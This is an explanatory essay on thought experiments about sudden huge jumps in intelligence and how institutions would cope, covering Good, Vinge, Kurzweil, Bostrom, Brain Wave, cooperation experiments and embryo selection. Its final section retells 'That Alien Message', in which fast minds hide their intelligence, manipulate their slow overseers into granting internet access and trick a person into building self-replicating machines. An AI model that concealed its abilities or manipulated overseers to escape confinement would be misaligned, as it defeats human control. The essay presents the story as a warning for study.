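# Thought experiments about sudden, very large jumps in intelligence and how institutions would respond

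## What a million-fold increase in intelligence could mean

Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and novelists have long used thought experiments in which people or machines quickly become vastly more intelligent. They ask how such a change would affect governments, courts, markets, science and relations between rival powers. The most important cases involve a jump, meaning a rise in intelligence so large and quick that existing institutions cannot adjust while it happens. An institution here is a lasting set of rules and organisations that coordinates people, such as a court, a market, a treaty or the peer review of scientific papers. Institutions adjust through elections, appeals, negotiations and trial and error, which take time. Many also keep rigid schedules, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out could lag as the rest of the world speeds up.

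Writers on the subject often put the increase at a million-fold, but they have used that number for several different quantities, most of which are not intelligence.

### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its human makers could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth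 century, but nobody did. His argument is also incomplete, because the runaway continues only if each round of design leaves enough room for the next. Later mathematical models of growth make this condition precise.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the argument to a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, because he expected existing models of the world to stop working at that point. He noted that animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection does, while humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. He reported that writers of technically careful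 science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", since their extrapolations kept leading to minds they could not describe. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The best-known million-fold claim comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". A digest of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, restates this as a millionfold expansion of intelligence. Kurzweil is more careful in his introduction, where the millions refer to computational power relative to what biology supplies.

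Nineteen years earlier, on a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil had written that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. A summary of that book, AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, lays out the arithmetic. Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at around 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computers. That would buy a billion thousand-dollar machines, each with the capacity of all human brains combined. The 2005 figure compares a year's new machines with all of humanity, whereas the 2024 figure compares an augmented person with that person's own brain. Both figures count operations per second, and neither calculation includes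 a step that converts operations into intelligence.

### What a thought experiment can settle

Galileo tested the old rule that heavier bodies fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. Under that rule, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. Galileo had shown that the rule contradicts itself without dropping anything, but he still had to measure to learn how fast stones fall.

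Imagining a jump in intelligence can expose an assumption that an argument needs, but it can't show whether the assumption is true. Kurzweil, for example, concedes that the change he foresees would be beyond comprehension at our present level of intelligence, but says that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt." Suppose one company's staff get the enhancement five years before anyone else. Everyone outside the company would have to adapt to what those people do while still having ordinary brains. Kurzweil's reassurance therefore depends on enhancement spreading about as fast as the changes it causes. Whether it would spread that fast depends on prices, chip supply, patents and politics.

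Good argued that certain things would follow if a machine surpassed people at everything, including the design of machines. His missed date does not refute this argument, because the date was a separate claim based on guesses about engineering.

### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, his term for a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. According to the definition that Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* takes from Bostrom, a speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, it is especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and its builders can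 improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster than a human mind.

The million-fold figure is best supported for speed, because there it describes hardware. Good already expected computers to have a pulse rate "say a million" times that of the brain, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. Bostrom, writing for the website Edge in 2009, said that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. But a million-fold difference between components doesn't necessarily mean a million-fold difference between minds. Good himself thought that, even with the advantage in pulse rate, an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a very large number of things in parallel.

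The number of minds is not a reliable guide to intelligence either. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) grants that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, but observes no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. A million copies of a competent clerk could check a country's tax returns in an afternoon, but might get no closer to a new theory of physics than one clerk would.

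Vinge made a similar distinction between speed and quality two decades before Bostrom's book. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of canine life would add up to any human insight.

One reasonable objection to the dog example is that a person with enough paper can carry out, step by step, any computation that a computer can, so perhaps a better mind is only a faster one. This is right in principle, but the steps could take far longer than a lifetime, and someone who executes them blindly need not understand the result. Still, speed does often improve quality. Many search programs find better answers when they run longer, and Hutter concludes that nobody can easily draw a clear boundary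 between speed and intelligence. The distinction remains worth keeping because each form of superintelligence strains a different part of how institutions work. Faster minds outpace deadlines, so a regulator who has thirty days to respond may be answering a proposal that its makers abandoned long before. Large numbers of additional minds fill every queue. Better minds make review itself difficult, since the judge or referee may be unable to follow the argument however much time the rules allow.

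### Who jumps, how far, how fast, and with how much warning

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people whose computer interfaces are intimate enough for them to count as superhuman, and in people whose brains are biologically improved. These routes differ in who becomes more intelligent. A superhuman computer would leave every voter, judge and general as intelligent as before, while a drug that improved the brain might raise the intelligence of all of them, or only of those who could afford it.

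The imagined jumps vary in size as much as in route, from an intelligence somewhat cleverer than anyone alive to Kurzweil's increase of many millions of times. They also vary in pace. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the event, or a day or two, and cited a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. Kurzweil spreads the change over years, from the 2030s to 2045. Vinge also thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers who triggered it, whereas Kurzweil published his date forty years ahead. A faster jump doesn't necessarily mean less warning. If everyone knows that a jump will take one week in ten years' time, legislators have ten years to prepare, but a three-year jump inside a secret laboratory gives them no warning.

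A jump is different from a discontinuity, which is a break from the earlier trend, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a court needs twenty months to decide who is liable when an AI adviser ruins a client, and the computing power behind each new adviser has doubled every month since the first one went on sale and continues to double. Over the twenty months it grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so there is no discontinuity. For the court it may well be a jump, because it ends up ruling on a product with about a millionth of the computing power of those then on the market. Conversely, a chess program that gains ten years' worth of strength overnight breaks its trend, but no treaty or court has to change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the related point that a tenfold speed-up in AI research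 would introduce many of the dangers even if the underlying curve kept its shape.

### Why "a million times more intelligent" has no fixed meaning

Chess has a better scale of ability than almost any other intellectual activity, and the trouble shows up even there. Statisticians can assign each player a strength such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The familiar Elo rating is a logarithm of that strength:

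rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of strengths)

A player who is a million times stronger, in the sense of having million-to-one odds, is therefore 400 × 6 = 2,400 points ahead. That is roughly the gap between a weak club player at about 1,200 and a top chess engine at about 3,600, though the comparison is loose because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. The same difference in play can be described as a million-fold difference in strength or as 2,400 points. The engine also has three times the club player's rating, but that ratio is meaningless because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

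The choice of scale also changes how past progress looks. If a line of chess programs gains 60 Elo points a year for forty years, its rating rises in a straight line by 2,400 points, while its strength compounds at about 41 percent a year and ends a million times higher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess to warn against reading too much into either picture, and adds that the problem is worse for intelligence in general. Researchers do not agree on what to measure. Even if they agreed on how to rank every system by intelligence, the ranking would not determine how far apart to place the systems on a scale.

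Hutter shows how easily a change of scale can make bounded progress look like an intelligence explosion. Perfect chess exists in theory, so we can give perfect play an intelligence score of 1 and every real program a lower score, I. If we report 1/(1 − I) instead, a program at 0.9 gets 10, one at 0.999999 gets a million, and the score approaches infinity as a program nears perfection, although the program has fewer and fewer mistakes left to correct. A huge multiplier may therefore represent very little improvement. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he still thinks small differences can matter, because a tiny advantage can decide who survives a winner-take-all contest.

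Engineers see the same effect in reliability. An assistant that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails once in a hundred tasks, while one that gets 99.999999 percent right fails once in a hundred million. The second goes a million times longer between failures, although its success rate is less than one percentage point higher. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital, but it would not necessarily mean that the assistant could do anything new.

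Language models have already gone through a roughly million-fold increase in effective training compute, the amount of raw computation that would have produced the same performance without any improvement in methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 100,000 to one million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, released around four years earlier. Including improvements made after the main training run brings the factor closer to ten million. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that was mostly meaningless, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science, law, history and programming. But these factors measure what went into the models, so they don't show how many times more intelligent GPT-4 was. Someone who learned the figure in 2019 could not have used it to predict whether the courts would soon stop functioning or lawyers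 would soon get a useful drafting tool.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, go further and call the attempt to quantify intelligence "highly misleading". They ask what creature is a thousand times less intelligent than an average person, and whether it would be a lizard or perhaps an insect. That question has no answer, and neither does the same question about a creature many times more intelligent. Their objection applies more to the numbers than to the thought experiments, which usually don't need them. Saying that a firm's staff are a million times more intelligent is too vague to reason about, but a thought experiment can instead say that they can finish a year of legal research in a minute.

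### Whether anyone outside would notice

Hutter raised a stranger difficulty by imagining a society of software minds in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers, while ordinary humans watch from outside. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the outside world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. The humans can at first record events and replay them in slow motion, with a growing lag. Later their recording equipment can't keep up, and they can monitor only coarse statistical properties.

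Even a perfect recording might not help the watchers, because an efficient society has good reasons to compress its information, and a standard mathematical result shows that maximally compressed data look exactly like random noise. Hutter doubts that the watchers would still connect what they saw with intelligence, and he asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither side experiences it.

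The puzzle depends on the minds keeping to themselves. Hutter contrasts this inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers, with an outward one that converts more and more matter. In the outward case, humans would soon be competing with the expanding machines for resources, and they would not mistake that for noise. Less drastic contact would also be visible. If the minds traded, filed lawsuits, published proofs or designed weapons, people could observe the results without understanding how the minds had reached them. Officials could be quite sure that something had changed and still be unable to tell whether the minds were better, faster or just far more numerous.

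## People become far more intelligent, all at once or only some of them

Humans watch the jump from outside in Hutter's puzzle, but in Poul Anderson's science-fiction novel *Brain Wave* (1954), every person and animal on Earth becomes about five times as intelligent within weeks. This happens because Earth drifts out of a field that has dampened nerve signals for millions of years. "Five times" is no more exact than "a million times", but Anderson shows the change through particular cases. Black Gate's *Humanity Uplifted*, a chapter-by-chapter account of the book, lists several of them. A rabbit works out how to escape a trap, a boy doing his algebra homework gets halfway to differential calculus, and Archie Brock, a farmhand who has always thought himself dim, suddenly grasps how far away the stars must be.

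Two months later most of the shops in the nearby town have closed, and city people have rioted or fled to the country. Society breaks down even though almost everyone has become more able. This may be because people this intelligent can't live under the old arrangements, however slowly they got there, or because the arrangements had no time to change. To separate these causes, we can retell the story with the same fivefold increase spread over a hundred years and see which failures remain.

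### What fails in *Brain Wave*, and why

Routine work stops first because people with dull jobs refuse to do them. HILOBROW's *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (35)*, another account of the novel, adds that white-collar professionals reject the rat race too. Higher intelligence would make these workers bored even if it came slowly, but the shortages come from the speed of the change. Early in the book, an elevator operator wonders about taking a course. Real cities lost nearly all their elevator operators in the decades after the Second World War, but the elevators kept running because landlords had time to install push-button controls. With a century to adapt, employers with bored workers could share out the worst tasks and build machines for the rest, but in a few weeks they could do little more than offer higher wages.

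Money is a harder case. A man at the town's grocery tells Brock that ownership only ever meant being free to do what you like with a thing, and that by this definition "there was very little complete ownership anywhere in the world." His town now shares things out with little formal government. Anderson implies that clever people see through money, but they would still need something to do its job. Neighbours in a town can manage by talking, but prices help strangers on different continents decide who gets scarce copper, and a cleverer buyer still doesn't know how badly a distant stranger needs it. In the hundred-year version money probably survives, so its failure in the novel looks like a result of speed. Wages and prices stop working when the workers walk out and the shelves are empty.

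Russians and Chinese rebel against their communist rulers, and colonial rule in Africa collapses. The speed of the change explains this better than higher intelligence alone, because a chain of command relies on subordinates behaving next week as they did last week, whereas the police and soldiers have gained as much intelligence as the rebels. In New York, however, government grows. Felix Mandelbaum, a union official, becomes a fixer for the city and then its chief administrator, since millions of people in one place need somebody to organise the food supply. The novel therefore gives little support to the idea that very intelligent people would need no government.

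Religions multiply rather than die out. A prophet who calls himself the Third Ba'al draws thousands to mass meetings. One character explains that people who never had an original thought have started thinking with only their old fears and prejudices to go on, so that "most of their new mental energy goes to elaborate rationalization." This happens mainly because the change is sudden. Adults who become more intelligent overnight still hold the beliefs they formed before, whereas a child who grew up with the higher intelligence would use it to form and test beliefs from the start. Some of the rationalization would remain even if the change were gradual, because more intelligent people are also better at defending their mistakes.

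With animals, the intelligence itself causes most of the trouble. Hens escape from the henhouse, a pig opens a gate, and a horse deliberately breaks the plough that Brock tries to hitch it to. Fences and traps work only on creatures that can't reason their way out. Brock also has to slaughter a sheep, and wonders how the rest of the flock will react if they see it. Farmers with a century to prepare could fit better locks, but locks wouldn't solve that problem. Once sheep understand what slaughter is, people must either stop killing them or hold them captive knowing that they understand, and more time to prepare would only postpone that choice.

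The novel also shows how quickly people come to depend on a new level of ability. Peter Corinth, a physicist, helps to fly the first starship, which strays back into the dampening field. The crew's intelligence fades, they can no longer handle the ship they built when they were more intelligent, and they get home months late. Meanwhile, Corinth's wife Sheila, who has broken down under the strain of the change, has used electroshock equipment on herself to return her mind to roughly its old level.

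None of this is evidence about what real people would do. In the podcast *Classic SF with Andy Johnson*, Johnson complains that Anderson lets genius alone produce enormous technical advances and largely neglects the systems and skills needed to keep a society running, let alone launch a starship. The criticism is fair, since even geniuses would have to wait for the steel to build a ship, and it also applies to much later writing on the subject.

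Anderson is more convincing about how people rank against each other. Brock becomes a genius by the old standards, but so does everyone else, and his neighbours still regard him as simple. Multiplying everyone's intelligence by the same factor keeps the ratios between people the same, but it makes communication between them much more unequal. By the end the gap is so wide that most of humanity decides to leave the planet to people like Brock and to the animals.

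### If everyone were twice as intelligent

One of Anderson's characters remarks that "basic personality does not change." Two intelligence researchers said much the same in Live Science's *What If Humans Were Twice as Intelligent?* (2012), an article about a milder jump, from an average IQ of 100 to an average of 200. The article concedes that this would not be a true doubling of intelligence, just as doubling a chess rating does not double skill. Psychologist Earl Hunt estimated that about one person in 10 billion has an IQ of 200, so the question is effectively about a planet where the average person is as intelligent as Isaac Newton.

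Richard Haier, a neuroscientist, expected the Newtons to learn a language in weeks and to solve some hard technical problems, perhaps cheap desalination. He did not expect a better society, because intelligence is independent of personality and the same range of personalities would remain. Newton himself, for example, was a notorious misanthrope. Hunt thought petty crime would fall, but that fraud might increase and become more sophisticated. The officials who write and enforce the rules would be smarter too, so he left open which side would win.

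Hunt's lack of concern is reasonable if the two sides improve equally and work at the same pace, but they usually don't. A fraudster can use a loophole the day he finds it. A regulator who finds it the same day must still draft a rule, consult the firms it affects and perhaps defend it in court. Extra intelligence would help the regulator find the loophole sooner, but most of the delay that follows would remain.

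Hunt expected only a small shift away from religious faith, while Anderson imagined new cults filling halls. The two predictions are compatible because Hunt relied on correlations among people who had their whole lives to get used to their intelligence, and Anderson's converts have had a few weeks.

### What experiments have found about intelligence and cooperation

Economists can test Haier's claim that smarter people would not cooperate better, at least for ordinary differences in intelligence. They use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) uses a version in which two cooperators get 48 points each and two defectors get 25 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player gets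 12. After every round there is a 75 percent chance that the same pair plays again, so a match lasts four rounds on average.

Suppose your partner cooperates until you first defect and then defects for good. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If you defect at once and keep defecting, you can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Defecting gains you only 2 points in the first round and leaves you 67 points worse off overall.

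Proto and colleagues had students at the University of Warwick take a test of abstract reasoning, then split them by score without telling them. Two days later each student played many matches against changing partners from the same group. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but over the session the higher-scoring group's rate rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the lower-scoring group's stayed at about 40 percent. The full set of experiments, which included other games and splits by personality, had 792 participants.

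The higher scorers were not simply nicer. When the experimenters cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The groups also did equally well in games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain. The lower scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated, as if they had lost track of their own plan. Proto and colleagues describe such slips with a standard formula:

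chance of a mistake = 1 / (1 + e^(λd))

Here d is how much better the right choice is than the wrong one, and λ is the player's precision, which they assume rises with intelligence. If λd goes from 2 to 4, the chance of a mistake falls from about 12 percent to about 2 percent. Mistakes compound over repeated rounds. If one mistake by either player ends cooperation, two players who each make mistakes 12 percent of the time cooperate for all four rounds in 0.88⁸ of cases, or 36 percent. At 2 percent, they do so in 85 percent of cases.

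Later work has mostly supported this account. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025), a large replication of a follow-up study by the same team, again found that intelligence does not predict cooperation in the first round and that more intelligent players make fewer errors. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, prevented such errors by having 394 Purdue University students each pick a complete strategy from a list of ten, which a computer then carried out. Cognitive ability did not predict cooperation there, although it did predict whether students reasoned a step further about what others would choose. Intelligence therefore seems to help cooperation largely by reducing errors.

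Haier was partly wrong, because groups of more intelligent people can cooperate far more without any change of personality. But we can learn very little from this result about a huge increase in intelligence. In the formula, raising λd from 4 to 8 takes the share of intact matches from 85 to more than 99 percent, so a player a million times more precise than a careful student would play this game about as well as the student does.

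The experiments also cover a narrow range of people. The follow-up, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), tested 214 people with IQs from 76 to 127. Participants in the laboratory also had only two choices, to cooperate or defect. Outside it, far more intelligent people would look for moves that the rules did not cover, such as hiding a defection or arranging never to need the partner again. The last possibility matters most, since cooperation collapsed even among the higher scorers when the game was likely to end soon. It also makes it hard to bargain with a rival who may soon be much stronger.

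The 2022 experiment is closer to a world in which people differ. Half of the players played only with others from their own half of the scale, and the rest played with everyone. In the first twenty matches, the separated low scorers cooperated about 22 percent less often than the mixed groups, and the separated high scorers about 10 percent more often. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall. Lower scorers gained and higher scorers lost a little. The higher scorers were also slower to forgive a defection.

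Those players did not know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) found that revealing intelligence hampers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trust less able partners less. If some people visibly jumped ahead in intelligence, everyone they dealt with would know about the gap.

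### When only some people jump

Hunt ended his answers to Live Science by asking what would happen to society if a tenth of the population became hugely intelligent while the rest stayed the same or declined slightly.

Nancy Kress explored a version of this in *Beggars in Spain*, a 1991 novella that she expanded into a novel in 1993. Wealthy parents pay to have their children genetically engineered so that they never need to sleep. The Sleepless, as they are called, have eight extra hours a day to study and work. They are also more intelligent and more cheerful than other people, and are later found to hardly age. As the first of them reach adulthood and start taking the best grades and jobs, public curiosity turns into resentment. Local laws discriminate against them, and prisoners murder one of their leaders, Tony Indivino. Many of the others withdraw to a guarded enclave called Sanctuary.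 Later, a consumer movement urges ordinary people to buy only goods made by other sleepers.

Kress's title comes from an argument between Indivino and the heroine, Leisha Camden, who grew up believing that decent people deal with one another through voluntary contracts. Indivino asks what she would do about a beggar in Spain who has nothing to trade. She might give him a dollar, but Indivino also asks about a hundred beggars who hate her for having it. The puzzle arises because both sides of a contract must offer something, and a large enough difference in ability can leave one side with nothing the other wants.

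Everyone can see the Sleepless coming for most of two decades, so the speed of the change isn't to blame. Legislators do act, but much of what they do is shut the newcomers out, which shows that an institution can have time to respond and still respond badly.

### Embryo selection and a warning measured in decades

The real method closest to Kress's story is embryo selection. A couple using in-vitro fertilisation usually has several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each, add up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants, and let the parents implant the embryo with the highest predicted score for some trait. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out what this could do for intelligence. They assumed that future predictors would reveal differences between sibling embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The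 expected gain is then

gain = 7.5 × (how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations)

With two embryos, the second factor is 0.56 and the gain is 4.2 points. With ten, the factor is 1.54 and the gain is 11.5 points. A hundred embryos give 18.8 points and a thousand give 24.3, so going from ten embryos to a thousand only slightly more than doubles the gain.

Present methods fall well short of that assumption. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that with the predictors of the time the top-scoring embryo would be only about 2.5 points above the average one. Companies have sold the service anyway. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that some American parents were paying up to $50,000 for tests that included a prediction of each embryo's intelligence. The more established use is medical. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human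 intelligence and writes online as tsvibt, notes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that screening companies already help parents to lower their future children's risk of disease. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification.)

Under the generous assumption that every parent in a country used Shulman and Bostrom's ideal predictor to select the best of ten embryos, average IQ among newborns would rise by 11.5 points in a generation of about 25 years, or nearly five points a decade. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and courts and parliaments kept functioning. Psychologists dispute how much of that rise was a real gain in intelligence, so the comparison is only rough.

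The top of the distribution would change more than the average. If the whole bell curve moves up by 11.5 points, about nine times as many people score above 145. Elite universities and research laboratories would notice this long before most employers. Even they would have time to prepare, because the children would reach primary school at five or six, university and voting age at eighteen, and parliament later still. A legislature could see how the first cohort did at school before deciding whether the second should have access on the same terms.

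Iterated selection could make the step much larger. If biologists learned to turn an embryo's cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed and select several generations in the laboratory before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add somewhat less than 65 IQ points at most. In the discussion below Benson-Tilsen's essay, one commenter guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could bring strong methods of this kind within five or ten years. Another guesses about fifty years and calls it wild guesswork. Either way, the first child with a 65-point advantage would still spend years learning to talk, read and do algebra, which would give institutions some warning. They would lose that warning only if the method worked on adults, as a brain implant or a drug might.

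### Would smarter people make catastrophe less likely?

In 2009 the philosopher Anders Sandberg argued that a slow rise in intelligence would be more likely to make the world safer than more dangerous. The danger is that even a slow rise might help people build things that could kill everyone. Sandberg pointed out that most of the great deliberate disasters of the past happened because societies let murderous leaders or processes run their course, and that individuals who broke the rules did far less harm. Such disasters would become rarer if smarter citizens made societies more resilient. He also cited research that links average test scores with the quality of government.

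Critics replied that good government may lead to good scores, by producing good schools, rather than the other way round. They also worried less about tyrants than about well-meaning, fairly clever people causing accidents with new technology. History is a poor guide to such accidents, because nobody before the twentieth century could have ended civilisation by mistake.

In two essays, Benson-Tilsen has since argued both sides of whether smarter humans would raise or lower the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, kills everyone. Both essays assume that AGI will do so unless somebody first works out how to give it safe goals. Many researchers reject that assumption, and readers who also reject it will see less at stake either way.

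The first argument in tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 1* is the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised. Anyone who thinks that more intelligence would be harmful should say whether less would be better. If they say no, they must believe that humanity is already at exactly the best level, which would be a strange coincidence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* contains the reply that it need not be a coincidence. Laws, norms and regulators have adapted to people as they are, so they would work less well after a fast change in either direction. This reply is strong against a sudden increase but weak against a gradual one, since institutions could adapt along the way. The same distinction applies to most of the failures in *Brain Wave*.

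Benson-Tilsen's deeper argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. On this view, making AI safe is like surgery, so greater intelligence helps careful people more than reckless ones. The second essay replies that research on new kinds of AI also depends on difficult ideas, so smarter people would speed it up. Regulation depends much more on explaining, persuading and negotiating, which greater intelligence does little to speed up. If research accelerates and regulation doesn't, regulators may at some point be unable to keep up with researchers at all, much as the police have been unable to keep up with people who pirate films. This seems the strongest objection on either side, because it holds even if every enhanced person means well.

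More hopefully, abundance might remove the motive to build AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, fewer people would want to gamble on AGI to do it. But AI research would still offer the enhanced people money and status, and governments or companies that feared being overtaken by them might rush to build AGI.

Smarter researchers might also see the danger and stop. A commenter on the second essay, who reports an IQ of about 145 and first estimates that 11 million people score higher, doubts this. Almost none of those people work on the risks of AI, so the commenter concludes that strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Later estimates in the same exchange cut the number to several million, which hardly affects the argument. But some of these people may have considered the danger and judged it small, in which case their inaction reflects disagreement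 and isn't evidence of how good their judgement is.

The remaining concern is that people might become more intelligent without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The first essay answers that judgement is itself a difficult mental task, so more brainpower should help with it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the companion website to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that enhanced people would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. This is more reassuring about their kindness than about their self-control, since people with ordinary human emotions started every past war.

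Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* describes a more drastic conclusion from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They want safe moral enhancements, if anyone ever develops them, to be compulsory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as a moral improvement and impose it on everyone else. Anderson's *Brain Wave* includes a similar plan. A small international group tries to launch a device that would return all humanity to its old intelligence for its own good, and Mandelbaum tells them this is megalomania.

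All of these arguments assume that the smarter humans arrive in time to matter. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* observes that a child born enhanced today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, and that AGI may come within 15. That delay gives courts and schools a long warning, but it also means that enhanced humans could arrive too late to help make AGI safe.

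## Minds that think a million times faster

Children with enhanced intelligence would still grow up, study and work at the ordinary pace. The speed version of the thought experiment instead takes minds no better than ours and runs them a million times faster. The usual candidate is a brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a human brain closely enough to think as the brain's owner did. Nobody can build one, and a fast one would need a lot of power. A brain uses about 20 watts, so an emulation that used the same power at normal speed would need about 20 megawatts to run a million times faster, enough for a small town.

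### A million-fold speed-up in ordinary units

A fast mind lives through a subjective year, meaning a year as it experiences time, in about 31.5 seconds. The rest is multiplication:

| Event | Time on the clock | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| A light signal travels to the far side of the Earth | 0.067 seconds | 18.5 hours |
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 5 days |
| A person speaks a short sentence | 4 seconds | 46 days |
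| A working day | 8 hours | about 900 years |
| A public consultation | 30 days | about 82,000 years |

Bostrom chose a milder factor of 10,000 for part of his own illustration, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes. At that speed an emulation reads a book in a few seconds, writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and watches a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (For a one-metre fall it would be an hour and a quarter.)

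For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, light travels only 300 metres per subjective second, not much faster than an airliner. Two such minds in the same building could chat normally, but a message from London to New York would take more than five subjective hours. Measured in subjective time, fast minds spread around the world would be worse connected than telegraph users were in the 1870s.

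In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes showing people a slowed-down video in which human beings hardly move, then asking them to imagine AI that runs 10 million times faster than a brain and sees us much as we see plants. (An intuition pump is an example built to prompt a particular judgement.) Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and thought that those who watched it came up with more ideas of their own about what could go wrong. He based this on conversations, not a controlled test. One commenter worked out from the frame rate that the video was probably slowed only about 26 times, so a million-fold gap is nearly 40,000 times larger than the one it shows.

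Other commenters objected that the film makes it easy to confuse fast thinking with fast action. The energy needed to move an object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI that relied on people to act would also have to wait for them.

### "That Alien Message"

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), the fast minds are human. Their world resembles ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

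One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as binary digits. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, having delivered some four million bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Nothing more arrives for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers spend that time on two main theories. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a pattern of cells that update by a simple rule.

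The second grid rules out the simple-rule theory and shows that some of the objects have moved. The third shows how their motion is changing, and the physicists have to make a major revision to their theory. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. They have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a handful of pictures.

The senders are tentacled creatures who live in that universe and run the human one as a computer simulation. They are slow and not very bright. Humans need millennia to collect enough frames to see that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". They decide to hide how clever they are. Once they can signal back, they talk the aliens into giving them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, work out how the local equivalent of proteins folds, and trick someone into mixing the contents of vials that came in the mail. The mixture assembles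 itself into tiny machines, which build better ones, and humans can finally act at their own speed. By then, about three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking to the humans, and half a billion years have passed for the humans.

Yudkowsky wanted to show that people greatly underestimate how much a mind can learn from little data. He claimed that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The story is also a warning to anyone who plans to confine such a mind.

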